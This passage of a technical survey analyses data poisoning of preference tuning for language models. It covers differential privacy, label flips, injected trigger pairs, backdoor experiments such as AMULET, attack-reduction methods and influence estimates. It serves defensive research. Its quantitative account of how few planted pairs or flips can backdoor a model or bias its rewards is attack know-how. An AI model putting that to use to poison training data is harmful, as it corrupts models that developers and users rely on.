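The guarantees above depend on what counts as a "record". In label privacy, neighbouring datasets share all their texts and differ in one preference label. Cho and Sun (2026) say in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* that much of the literature on private preference tuning uses this definition. They instead protect the whole comparison, including the prompt and both answers, because a user's prompt can be as sensitive as the judgement.

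| Protected record | One flipped label | One injected pair | An annotator with 6,400 dishonest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | covered | only the label's effect | counts as 6,400 records |
| Whole comparison | covered | covered | counts as 6,400 records |
| Annotator | covered | covered | covered |

Label privacy gives partial protection against injection. It limits how much the model can change because the attacker's labels differ from those an honest judge would have given the same texts, but it does not limit the effect of the texts themselves.

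The ε that applies to a planted label can also be twice the published value, depending on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some definitions let them differ by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. Under an add-or-remove definition, an injected pair counts as one change, but a replaced comparison counts as a removal plus an addition, so its guarantee is 2ε.

Group privacy is an impractical way to protect against a prolific annotator, because keeping the factor below 2 for 6,400 labels requires an ε of about 0.0001 per label. The alternative is to limit each person's total contribution, which *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) describes as the usual route to user-level privacy. When a few people supply most of the labels, as in Anthropic's project, that limit affects most of the dataset. The developer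 would have to recruit many more annotators or accept that most of the labels have little influence.

### Noise on gradients and noise on labels

The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
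3. Add the gradients together, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy sum.

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C for any network, and the noise in every coordinate has scale σC. An accounting theorem gives the total privacy loss over all steps. The resulting ε depends on σ, the sampling probability, the number of steps and δ, but not on C, because the noise scales with C.

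Model size doesn't affect ε either, but it does affect quality. The clipped gradient is never longer than C, while the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. That length is about 45σC with 2,049 parameters and about 320σC with 102,400.

Randomized response adds noise to the labels before training. The developer keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reverses it otherwise. The two probabilities have a ratio of e^ε, so this satisfies label privacy with δ = 0, provided the attacker acts before the randomization. To hold the factor at 2 against one flip, the developer keeps two thirds of the labels. To hold it at 2 against ten flips, the developer keeps 51.7%, and against 800 flips, 50.02%.

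When judges are split fairly evenly, the information in a randomized label shrinks with the square of the difference between the probabilities of keeping and reversing it. If the guarantee covers one flip, 160,000 randomized labels are worth about 17,800 ordinary ones. If it covers ten flips, they are worth about 190, and if it covers 800, less than one. This much information is lost because the method keeps labels secret even from someone who reads every randomized label, which a defence against poisoning doesn't need. The method also reverses planted and honest labels at the same rate, so it makes the effects of both harder to see in the finished model without weakening planted labels relative to honest ones.

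### A private reward model and the policy built from it

In RLHF, the preference labels affect the policy only through the reward model, and Cho and Sun's method relies on this. If a reward model is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is anything computed from it without looking at the comparisons again, a property called post-processing. This holds because any set of final policies corresponds to a set of reward models that would lead to them, and the definition of differential privacy already applies to that set. The developer can therefore tune the policy for as long as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

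The factor 1/τ, which loosened the stability limits, does not affect ε, because ε limits how often an outcome occurs, not how far the scores move. However, the condition about not looking at the comparisons again is strict. If a developer first fine-tunes the reference model on the preferred answers from the same dataset, the attacker's text can also influence the model through that step.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the noise has to be added while training the policy. Cho and Sun argue that this is harder. The gradient of a linear reward model has a fixed maximum length, whereas the DPO gradient contains the gradient of a log-probability, which can be arbitrarily large when an answer is improbable. Clipping the gradient to limit a label's influence therefore also distorts training.

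Their language-model experiment used Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, and 40,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, 32,000 of them for training. They froze the network and trained only a linear layer of 2,049 parameters on top of it, using DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵. For comparison, they trained a private DPO policy and a two-stage private RLHF policy, each with 102,400 trainable parameters.

| Method | Metric on held-out pairs | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
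|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | Reward accuracy | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | Win rate by log-probability | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private two-stage RLHF | Win rate by log-probability | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The way the models were tested makes the comparison less decisive. For the policies, Cho and Sun counted how often the preferred answer had the higher total log-probability, which DPO doesn't train for. DPO rewards gains over the reference model, and a long preferred answer can gain a lot and still be less probable than a short rejected one. Cho and Sun also used the private reward model only to pick the best of several answers from the untuned Gemma, without tuning a policy against it. In their worked example, where a user asks for an executive's phone number, the reward model selected an invented number when given two or four candidates and a refusal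 when given eight or more.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ten planted comparisons could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most 0.24%. At ε = 2, the guarantee gives no useful limit for ten comparisons. None of the three privacy budgets gives any limit for 160 planted comparisons, which is half a percent of the training set.

### The cost in answer quality

Cho and Sun's experiment does not directly measure how much accuracy is lost to noise, because they report no score for the same reward model trained without it. Accuracy rose by less than one point when ε went from 0.5 to 2, so noise was probably not the main constraint. They suggest that the frozen features limited accuracy instead. In their simulations with 1,000 comparisons, seven features, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty, the private reward model missed 43% of the possible improvement, and private DPO ended 4.8 times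 as far from the optimum as the untuned reference policy. With a weaker penalty, the two methods performed about the same.

They also prove how the cost scales. With d features, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order

(1/τ)·[d/n + d/(n²ε²)],

up to logarithmic factors. The d/n term is ordinary statistical error and the other term is the price of privacy, which matters only when n is below about 1/ε². At n = 160,000 and ε = 1 it is negligible. At ε = 0.00087, the budget that holds 800 records to a factor of 2, it is about eight times the ordinary error.

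A lower bound shows that no private algorithm can avoid the cost altogether. For a fixed τ, every one of them has, on some problem, a shortfall of order at least

max{d/n, min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))}.

The proof compares two problems that differ only in which answer is right for one rare prompt. A good learner must respond to the few comparisons that involve that prompt, but a private learner cannot respond strongly to them. Privacy therefore limits the influence of a few honest labels about a rare danger just as it limits the influence of a few planted ones. With 2,048 features and ε = 0.00087, the lower bound is no larger than the ordinary error, so the theory does not settle whether the extra error there is small or eightfold.

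The upper bound assumes that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. Without that coverage, accuracy can suffer far more, as in the linear reward model with λ = 0.001. Suppose the developer trains this model normally and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. To keep the factor at 2, with a δ of 10⁻⁵ for the whole group, the noise needs a standard deviation about five times the parameter change it has to mask. The standard deviation in every direction is then 0.065 for one flip, 0.65 for ten and 52 for 800. For comparison, ordinary training gave a weight of only 5.2 to a feature that decided all 160,000 comparisons. Even the noise for ten flips shifts a typical reward gap by more than the flips themselves could. The shift is random, so the attacker can't control its direction, but it still makes the answers worse.

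Language models have lost less performance in experiments with looser privacy budgets. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning at ε = 8. It kept 85% and 90% of the gain from non-private training on two mathematics benchmarks, but only 45% on a test of common sense. Raising the noise to the level for ε = 1 lowered the score on one of the mathematics benchmarks by at most another 1.2 points. The rewards came from automatic answer-checking rather than preference labels, so these results only suggest how much performance private preference tuning might lose. At ε = 8, the guarantee's factor on outcome probabilities is already about 3,000 for a single planted record.

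### Attacks on privately trained models

These factors describe the worst case over all datasets, attacks and outcomes, so real attacks may do much less damage. The attacks Ma and colleagues built did much less damage than their own theoretical limit allows. They suggest this is either because the limit uses only the definition of privacy and ignores how the learner works, or because their attacks were too weak.

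In the most relevant test, *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B while training it to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. Each poisoned text contained a trigger string and carried the attacker's label. The last three columns give the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
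|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training stopped an attack with 67 records that otherwise succeeded almost every time. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues say the pattern follows the group-privacy bound. It does loosely, since protection weakens as the number of planted records grows, but the bound is too weak to explain the result. For 67 records, its factor is about 10^29 at ε = 1 and more than 10^232 at ε = 8, so it doesn't limit the attack's success in either case. The eightfold difference in ε also barely changed how often the attack succeeded. Most of the protection probably came from something other than the proven guarantee.

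*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that clipping gradients to a small length sharply reduced the success of a targeted attack even without noise, although clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) found that noise did help against backdoors in image classifiers, but it also lowered accuracy, and other training settings mattered too. Methods that protect only the privacy of the labels sometimes gave a better trade-off between protection and accuracy in its tests. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), which presents an attack on image classifiers, private training pushed the attack's success rate below 15% only when it also lowered validation accuracy by more than 20%.

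Clipping may not protect against an attacker who plans for it. Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning to measure how private DP-SGD is. If someone can reliably tell models trained with k poisoned records from models trained without them, the true ε cannot be very small. A standard backdoor attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even with the noise switched off and therefore no finite ε guaranteed, because clipping had weakened the attack. They then designed poisoned records that push the model in the direction where the honest data vary least, which is similar to using a trigger feature that no honest comparison contains. With this attack, the measured lower bound came within about a factor of ten of the proven ε. Telling models apart is easier than making one misbehave in a chosen way, but the result leaves limited room for proving a smaller ε.

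If the most favourable reading is right, and a procedure with a proven ε of 1 has a true ε of 0.1, the factor for ten planted records falls from 22,000 to 2.7, which would be a useful guarantee. For 800 records, the factor is still about 10^34. Experiments at that scale are no more reassuring. In Waheed and colleagues' test, an attack using 673 poisoned records, just under 1% of the data, succeeded about half the time.

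## What proofs about linear models say: the flips an attacker needs and the quality lost

Stability and privacy limits hold for every possible dataset, so they must be loose enough to cover the most fragile one. When a model is linear in fixed features, the limits can be calculated for the developer's own comparisons. Theorists have used such models to calculate how many labels an attacker must flip to produce a chosen model. They have also bounded how much a corrupted fraction of labels can lower average answer quality.

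### The pull an attacker has to cancel

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyzes DPO with log-linear policies. The log-odds between two answers are then θ·Δψ, where θ holds the parameters and Δψ is the difference between the answers' feature vectors, each of length at most 1. Since a flip changes the slope of the log-loss by exactly 1 and DPO's implicit gap carries a factor τ, flipping comparison i adds the vector

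v_i = τ·o_i·Δψ_i

to the summed training gradient, where o_i is +1 if the original label favors the first answer and −1 if it favors the second. This push is the same for every θ.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, which measures how strongly the honest labels and the penalty pull the model away from that point. The corrupted loss has its minimum at θ† only if the vectors v_i of the flipped comparisons add up to −g†. None of them is longer than 2τ, so the attacker needs at least

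‖g†‖/(2τ) flips.

An attacker who tolerates a leftover gradient of length e needs at least (‖g†‖ − e)/(2τ).

If all we know about g† is that the loss has curvature of at least λ, this inequality gives back the stability bound 2k/(nλ). Computing g† on real data can give a much stronger bound. In the earlier example, 16,000 of the 160,000 honest comparisons bear on the well-covered feature. The two answers in each of these differ by 1 in that feature, and half of the comparisons favor the answer with more of it while half favor the one with less. The attacker wants to raise the log-odds by w between two answers that differ only in this feature. If we ignore the penalty, the honest comparisons produce an opposing gradient of length 16,000·τ·(σ(τw) − ½). The table uses τ = 0.1.

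| Intended odds, starting from even | Length of g† | Lower bound on flips | Flips that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 1 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| 148 to 1 | 196 | 980 | 1,960 |
| 22,000 to 1 | 370 | 1,850 | 3,700 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of two because the bound allows for pairs whose features differ by 2. By the same formula, ten flips can change these odds by at most 5%, and 800 flips can raise them to at most 58 to 1. The stability bound allowed factors of 12 and about 10^87 for the same numbers of flips.

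However, the count applies to one target θ† at a time. Many choices of θ† will produce a bad answer to a given prompt, and an attacker who wants that answer can aim for any of them. If the two answers also differ in a feature that the data barely covers, the attacker can use that feature and need far fewer flips. A guarantee about the behaviour would need the smallest ‖g†‖ over all parameter settings that produce it, which the paper does not compute. Flipping labels alone still cannot implant a trigger string that never occurs in the data.

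The paper observes that a smaller τ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. But a smaller τ also shrinks g†. In the example, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the lower bound for odds of 2.7 to 1 from 200 flips to 20, because a smaller change in the implicit gap produces the same change in odds.

The paper also gives two certificates, conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach θ†. One uses the coherence μ, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between any two of the vectors v_i. With b for the length of the longest v_i, no such attack exists if

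(‖g†‖ − e)² > b²·(K + μK(K − 1)).

K flips would reach only √K times as far as one flip if all the pushes were at right angles, and K times as far if they were parallel. For 800 flips and b = 0.2, those distances are 5.7 and 160. But a single duplicated comparison sets μ to 1, and the certificate then reduces to the plain count.

The other certificate requires ‖g†‖ − e > √K·‖V‖, where V is the matrix with columns v_i and ‖V‖ is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. This norm grows when many comparisons point along the same feature. In the example, the 16,000 comparisons make the norm at least 12.6, so for 800 flips the certificate rules out only targets with a gradient above 358, while the plain count rules out all targets with a gradient above 160. On a large, repetitive dataset, the plain count may often be the best of the three.

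A certificate can fail even when no attack exists, and finding the smallest sufficient set of flips is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large instance. The paper tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). In a problem with 50 comparisons, both recovered the seven flips that the researchers had used to construct the target. After retraining on those flips, the policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But the target was reachable by construction, and seven flips are 14% of the labels, so the test gives little evidence about how many flips an attacker would need to reach a target chosen for their own purposes.

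### Why redundant data makes attacks cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and look for a cheaper one with the same result. Their model is a linear reward on d fixed features. Write x_i for the difference between the two answers' features and p_i for the probability that a judge prefers the first. The gradient of the expected log-loss at reward parameters r is

Σ (σ(r·x_i) − p_i)·x_i.

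The labels affect training only through the sum Σ p_i·x_i, a vector with d entries, so any two labellings with the same sum produce the same reward model.

The attacker can exploit this by solving a convex program. Let u_i be the change that the original attack makes to p_i. The attacker replaces these with changes ζ_i that minimize the total Σ|ζ_i|, subject to Σ ζ_i·x_i = Σ u_i·x_i and to every probability staying between 0 and 1. Standard software solves this quickly because the program allows fractional changes to a label, but rounding them to whole flips introduces some error.

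The program has n unknowns and d equations. When n is close to d, the equations allow almost no choice of which labels to flip. When n is much larger, many sets of flips have the same combined effect, and some are smaller than others. For example, flipping one pair with feature difference x can replace flipping two pairs with difference x/2. In simulations with random features, an attacker could use fewer flips once there were about five comparisons per feature. The ratio is much higher when a linear model on top of a language model is trained on a large preference dataset.

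There is a lower limit on the size of an equivalent attack. Let Pu be the projection of the original changes u onto the space, of at most d dimensions, that the reward model can respond to. The smallest equivalent attack has size at least ‖Pu‖² divided by the largest entry of Pu. In the simulations, the true minimum lay between this bound and a simple upper estimate three to four times as large.

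Kusaka and colleagues then tested the idea on real models, training all the weights with DPO at τ = 0.1. The original attack, RLHFPoison, flipped 5% of the labels to make the model write longer answers. The table shows how much longer the answers became than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, reduced attack | Flips saved |
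|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of comparisons per feature in all six rows, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with fewer training comparisons than features, there was no reduction. The theory also predicts that the attack's effect stays the same, which held on PKU-SafeRLHF but not on HH-RLHF. With Phi-3.5-mini, the reduced attack used 30% fewer flips and lost half its effect, so each remaining flip achieved less. The theory assumes fixed features, but these runs changed them.

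Even the reduced attacks are large for the reference setting. A 5% attack on HH-RLHF flips 8,040 labels, and cutting that by 30% leaves about 5,600, seven times the largest budget considered here. Small attacks can probably be reduced less. To reproduce the original push exactly, the flips must satisfy one equation per feature. With random features, a set of flips much smaller than the number of features, d, is usually already the smallest solution, which is the fact compressed sensing relies on. With 4,096 features, there would be little room to reduce an attack of ten well-chosen flips.

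Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, when features stay fixed during training, adding more of them never reduces the number of label flips needed to reach a given target reward, because each one adds an equation the attacker must satisfy. This doesn't show that a bigger model is safer. The theorem compares the same target under both sets of features, and a richer set also lets the attacker aim at rewards that the smaller set could not express.

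### Enforcing a whole policy with injected pairs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many injected pairs are enough to make the tuned model follow a target policy on every prompt. It assumes, generously to the attacker, that the attacker can write two answers whose features differ by any chosen vector. The attack then consists of many copies of one comparison, whose feature difference points in the direction of the attacker's target parameters.

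As in the trigger example, each copy helps less as the model comes to agree with it. If the target reward gives the injected pair a gap of x, the pair's contribution is proportional to x/(1 + e^x), which peaks at 0.278 when x is about 1.28. Dividing the pull of the honest data by this peak gives the number of copies. For single-turn conversations and target reward parameters of length ‖ω‖, Nika and colleagues show that it's enough to inject about

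(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖)/0.278

pairs, with λ here the strength of a penalty added to the summed loss. At ‖ω‖ = 1 and n = 160,000, the second term alone comes to 1.15 million pairs, seven for every honest one.

This is an upper bound, so it gives a number of pairs that is enough for an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites the result as showing that attackers *need* a number of pairs proportional to the dataset, which the theorems do not prove. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts n, so it becomes vacuous for large datasets. With a summed penalty of 160, as in the earlier examples, it exceeds zero only if the target's parameters are at least about 17 away from the reference model's. Their conclusion that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF depends on this lower bound, so it has the same restriction.

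For many targets, the number of corrupted pairs an attacker needs does still grow in proportion to n. Like a flip, an injected pair adds a gradient of length at most 2τ, so an attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2τ) of them. If the target contradicts the honest data in directions that the data covers well, g† is a sum over thousands of comparisons and grows with n. If the target is a response to a trigger that no honest comparison contains, only the penalty contributes to g†, so the required number of pairs need not grow with n. Changing a model's behaviour on every prompt can therefore take many more corrupted pairs than adding one hidden response.

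### The average quality lost to a corrupted fraction

Zhou and colleagues bound how far the tuned model's true reward can fall below that of a comparison policy when an adversary sets a fraction α of the labels. They assume the true reward is linear in known features. If the features are scaled so that the difference between any two answers' features has length at most 1, and the true parameter vector has length at most B, then the true rewards of two answers differ by at most B.

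The bound starts from the error in the reward model's parameters. Averaged over the comparisons in the dataset, the root-mean-square error in predicted reward gaps that corruption causes is at most

√α/γ, where 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B).

Here γ is the smallest curvature of the log-loss when gaps stay within B. The curvature is ¼ at a gap of 0. It falls to about 1/150 at a gap of 5, where 99.3% of judges agree, because the loss is nearly the same at a gap of 5 as at 6.

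If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, a second bound, of order α/(γξ), applies to the parameters. Here ξ is the average squared feature difference in the least-covered direction. The squared length of a feature difference is at most 1 and is split among d directions, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d. The table uses the best case, ξ = 1/d, with d = 4,096, the number of features in Llama-2-7b, and omits ordinary sampling error.

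| Corrupted labels, k (n = 160,000) | √α/γ, B = 1 | √α/γ, B = 5 | α/(γξ), B = 1 | α/(γξ), B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 800 | 0.36 | 10.6 | 104 | 3,081 |
| Largest error possible | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

At α = 0.005, only the first column is informative. The bound for full coverage contains α where the other has √α, but it also divides by ξ, which more than cancels the advantage. Ignoring constants, it is smaller only if ξ exceeds √α, which at α = 0.005 means fewer than about 14 features. The constant in the proof also doubles the last two columns, so at B = 1 they are vacuous even for ten corrupted labels.

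The square root comes from attacks on features that few comparisons bear on. Suppose a share q of the comparisons bears on some feature, and the attacker uses the whole budget on them. The error in that feature's weight is of order α/(γq), and its contribution to the average error is √q times as large, or α/(γ√q). This contribution grows as q shrinks, until q reaches α. The attacker then controls every comparison that bears on the feature, and the contribution is √α/γ.

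Zhou and colleagues turn a limit on reward error into a limit on lost answer quality by tuning the policy pessimistically, choosing the one that does best under the least favorable reward parameters consistent with the data. This policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most 2√3·√(dκ) times the reward error, where κ measures how poorly the dataset covers the comparison policy's answers (κ = 1 is good coverage). With d = 4,096 and κ = 1, the multiplier is 222. The limit for one corrupted label at B = 1 is then 2.8, which exceeds the largest possible shortfall, 1.

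The factor √d appears to be avoidable. The proof bounds a squared length by d, but this is the squared length of an average vector measured against the second moments of the same vectors, so it never exceeds 1. Without the factor, the limits at B = 1 and κ = 1 are 0.044 for one label, 0.14 for ten and 1.25 for 800, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 515 labels. At B = 5 it becomes vacuous at 15 labels. A developer whose judges disagree about most pairs would get a modest guarantee against ten bad labels. Because a single large gap sets B for the whole dataset, a developer whose data include some near-unanimous comparisons would get almost no guarantee.

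DPO has no pessimistic step, so the corresponding bound requires good coverage of every policy the model could represent, not just the comparison policy. Zhou and colleagues note that this condition is often much harder to meet.

There is a limit to how much better proofs could tighten these numbers. Earlier work on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets proved that a shortfall of order dα is unavoidable in some problems even with full coverage, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the result carries over to preference labels. With d = 4,096, dα reaches about 1 at 39 corrupted labels. Intuitively, if 160,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 4,096 features, each feature gets about 39, so 39 labels are enough to corrupt every comparison for one feature. The attack does severe damage if the quality of most answers depends on that feature.

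### Why more data does not remove the error

Zhou and colleagues' proof splits the training gradient at the true parameters into two parts. One is the honest judges' randomness, which has mean zero and averages out at a rate of 1/√n. The other is the sum of the attacker's changes, divided by n. The attacker can make these changes all point in the same direction so that they don't cancel, and with αn changes their sum grows in proportion to n.

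No other training method can avoid this. If 50.25% of judges prefer the first answer in one pair and 49.75% do in another, an attacker who changes 0.5% of the labels can make either case look exactly like the other, so even unlimited data could not show which answer is better. On a group of prompts that supplies 1% of the comparisons, changing the same number of labels can turn a majority of 75% into a minority of 25%. More data does help if the attacker's budget stays at 800 labels. With 16 million comparisons, √α/γ at B = 1 drops from 0.36 to 0.036.

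Random errors behave differently. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with a known probability f below ½. They replace the DPO loss on each comparison with

[(1 − f)·(loss with the recorded label) − f·(loss with the label reversed)]/(1 − 2f).

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label, so the flips cause no systematic error. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the remaining error in the parameters at order √(d/n)/(1 − 2f), which approaches zero as the amount of data grows. At f = 0.005, the flips add 1% to the ordinary sampling error.

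This correction makes robust DPO robust only to random flips, not to flips an attacker chooses. Zhou and colleagues show that with log-linear policies their own estimator is the same as robust DPO, and that its error doesn't vanish when an adversary chooses the flips.

### Randomizing labels before the attacker acts

Randomized response, the method that reverses each label with a fixed probability to keep it private, uses the same correction. With privacy parameter ε, it shrinks the average difference between the two possible labels by a factor

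c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

and the learner multiplies by c(ε) to undo the shrinkage. If the attacker acts first, randomization weakens the planted labels along with the honest ones, and the correction restores both. If the attacker acts afterwards, the planted labels arrive at full strength and the correction magnifies them. The corruption term becomes c(ε)·√α/γ. The factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, so for 800 labels and B = 1, the limit on the average reward error rises from 0.36 to 0.78 and 7.2.

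The harmful order is the one to expect when annotators randomize their own labels before sending them in, because a dishonest annotator can skip the randomization and submit any label.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the effect in a small neural model, GPT2-large, trained with robust DPO on about 1,700 synthetic comparisons of financial advice. With ε = 0.5 and 10% corruption, the trained model beat the starting model in 64.4% of cases when corruption came first and in 58.6% when it came second. But the second procedure simply left more labels wrong, about 44% against 40%. The result fits the theory, but because the corruption hit random samples, it doesn't test an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt.

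### Other attackers and other models

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can change both the texts and the labels in a fraction α of the comparisons. Its theorems therefore also cover injected pairs that replace honest ones. The defence first filters out unusual features, then fits the reward model to the 1 − α of the comparisons that agree with it best and ignores the rest. This should work well against labels that contradict many others. A planted trigger is harder to remove, because the injected pairs agree with one another and no honest comparisons contradict them. Trimming by fit alone would discard honest comparisons on which judges were split before it discarded the injected pairs.

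*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the linear assumption. Its method adds to DPO a second penalty that discourages answers the reference model rarely gives, and replaces the log-loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The log-loss on a single label can be arbitrarily large when the model confidently predicts the opposite, whereas the squared difference never exceeds 1. But the paper assumes a weaker attacker, who can change only labels picked at random, each with probability α.

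The last column of the table gives only the part of each bound that depends on α, evaluated at α = 0.005.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Model | Dependence on α | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Nothing; flips are random | Log-linear | None as n grows | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues (linear) | Any αn labels | Linear | √α | 0.071 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Texts and labels of any αn comparisons | Linear | α^(1/4), √α or nearly α, depending on coverage | 0.27, 0.071 or 0.05 |
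| Zhou and colleagues (Square χPO) | Labels that chance selects | General | √α | 0.071 |

The omitted factors matter more than the powers of α. Mandal and colleagues' √α bound carries a factor of d^(3/2), which is about 262,000 for 4,096 features. Their bound for full coverage lacks the factor 1/γ, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its absence to an error in the proof. A revision from July 2026 still states the bound without that factor.

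The Square χPO bound contains e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, so it grows much faster than 1/γ. At R = 1 the corruption term is 0.52 before the remaining factors are applied, roughly half the possible loss. At R = 5 it is about 1,560, though a policy can lose at most 5. The bound also contains the square root of a coverage term, the average ratio of the comparison policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. If good behaviour means always giving an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries, that square root is 100. The theorem therefore extends the √α rate to neural networks but does not give a useful numerical bound for them.

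### What fixed features leave out

Most preference tuning changes all the weights, but a developer can satisfy the linear assumption exactly by freezing the language model and training only a final layer, as Cho and Sun did in their privacy experiment. The developer can then get the vectors v_i from the data and compute how many flips any particular target would take.

In that case a flip still changes the DPO gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the current parameters, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes. Each flip's effect changes as the others move the model, so neither an attacker nor a defender can simply add up the effects in advance. The loss may also have many minima, and Kusaka and colleagues point out that whether an attack succeeds can then depend on where training starts and which algorithm the developer uses.

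Kusaka and colleagues also work out the worst case for the defender, in which the network can rearrange its features freely. The d equations that an attack with fewer flips had to satisfy then reduce to one, which fixes only the total push along the attacker's target reward. The attacker could flip the pairs with the largest gaps under that reward and ignore all side effects. They consider this case too pessimistic, because the required rearrangement may not exist and training may not find it.

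The assumption of fixed features may be most misleading for triggers. A frozen model can respond to a planted string only through its existing features. If those features detect the string weakly, the attacker needs a large weight, which the penalty makes harder to reach. A network that trains all its weights can build a stronger feature for the string during tuning, so an attacker could need far fewer planted pairs against it than against the linear model.

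## What influence functions estimate, and where the estimate fails

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change, without retraining it, if some of its training examples changed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in modern machine learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. Developers can compute the estimate from their own model and data for any proposed change to the training examples, but it can be too high or too low.

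### Actual curvature instead of the worst case

Take the linear reward model again, with training objective F and minimum θ on the clean data. If corruption adds D to the average gradient, the clean gradient at the new minimum θ′ is −D, as in the stability argument. It is also roughly H(θ′ − θ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at θ, which records the curvature in every direction. Equating the two gives

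θ′ − θ ≈ −H⁻¹D.

The stability bound, ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ‖D‖/λ, has the same form but replaces H with its smallest possible value, the penalty's λ. Where data are plentiful, the bound is much larger than the influence estimate. In the earlier example, 16,000 honest comparisons cover the feature and the summed curvature is about 4,160, so the influence estimate for ten flips is 10/4,160 = 0.0024. This agrees with the exact answer, while the stability bound was 0.063.

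This formula is well suited to label flips. In a linear model, flipping a label adds the same vector to the gradient at every θ, so it doesn't change H at any given θ. The estimate can then be wrong only because H changes as θ changes.

For small attacks on a linear model, that error can be bounded, which turns the estimate into a proven limit. A comparison with reward gap g has curvature σ(g)σ(−g), and changing g by c changes the curvature by a factor of at most e^c in either direction. The stability bound shows that ten flips move no gap by more than 0.25, so the curvature between θ and θ′ is at least e^(−0.25), or 78%, of its value at θ. Ten flips can therefore move the well-covered weight by at most 0.0024/0.78 = 0.0031, a twentieth of the limit from the stability bound. For 800 flips, the stability bound lets gaps move by 20, so the curvature could in principle shrink by a factor of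 e^20, and the argument gives no useful limit.

### Adding, removing and flipping

In the trigger example, the attacker injects k pairs containing a string that no honest comparison contains, so the clean model gives the trigger feature a weight of 0. At that weight, each injected pair pushes with half its maximum strength and only the penalty resists, so the estimated weight after injection is k/(2nλ). A developer who already has the poisoned model would instead want to know how far the weight would fall without those pairs. The table covers adding the pairs, removing them, and flipping all their labels, for nλ = 160.

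| Change to the data | k | Estimated change in weight | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the trigger pairs | 10 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Adding the trigger pairs | 800 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| Removing them from the poisoned data | 10 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Removing them from the poisoned data | 800 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Flipping their labels | 10 | 0.0615 | 0.0615 |
| Flipping their labels | 800 | 2.63 | 2.36 |

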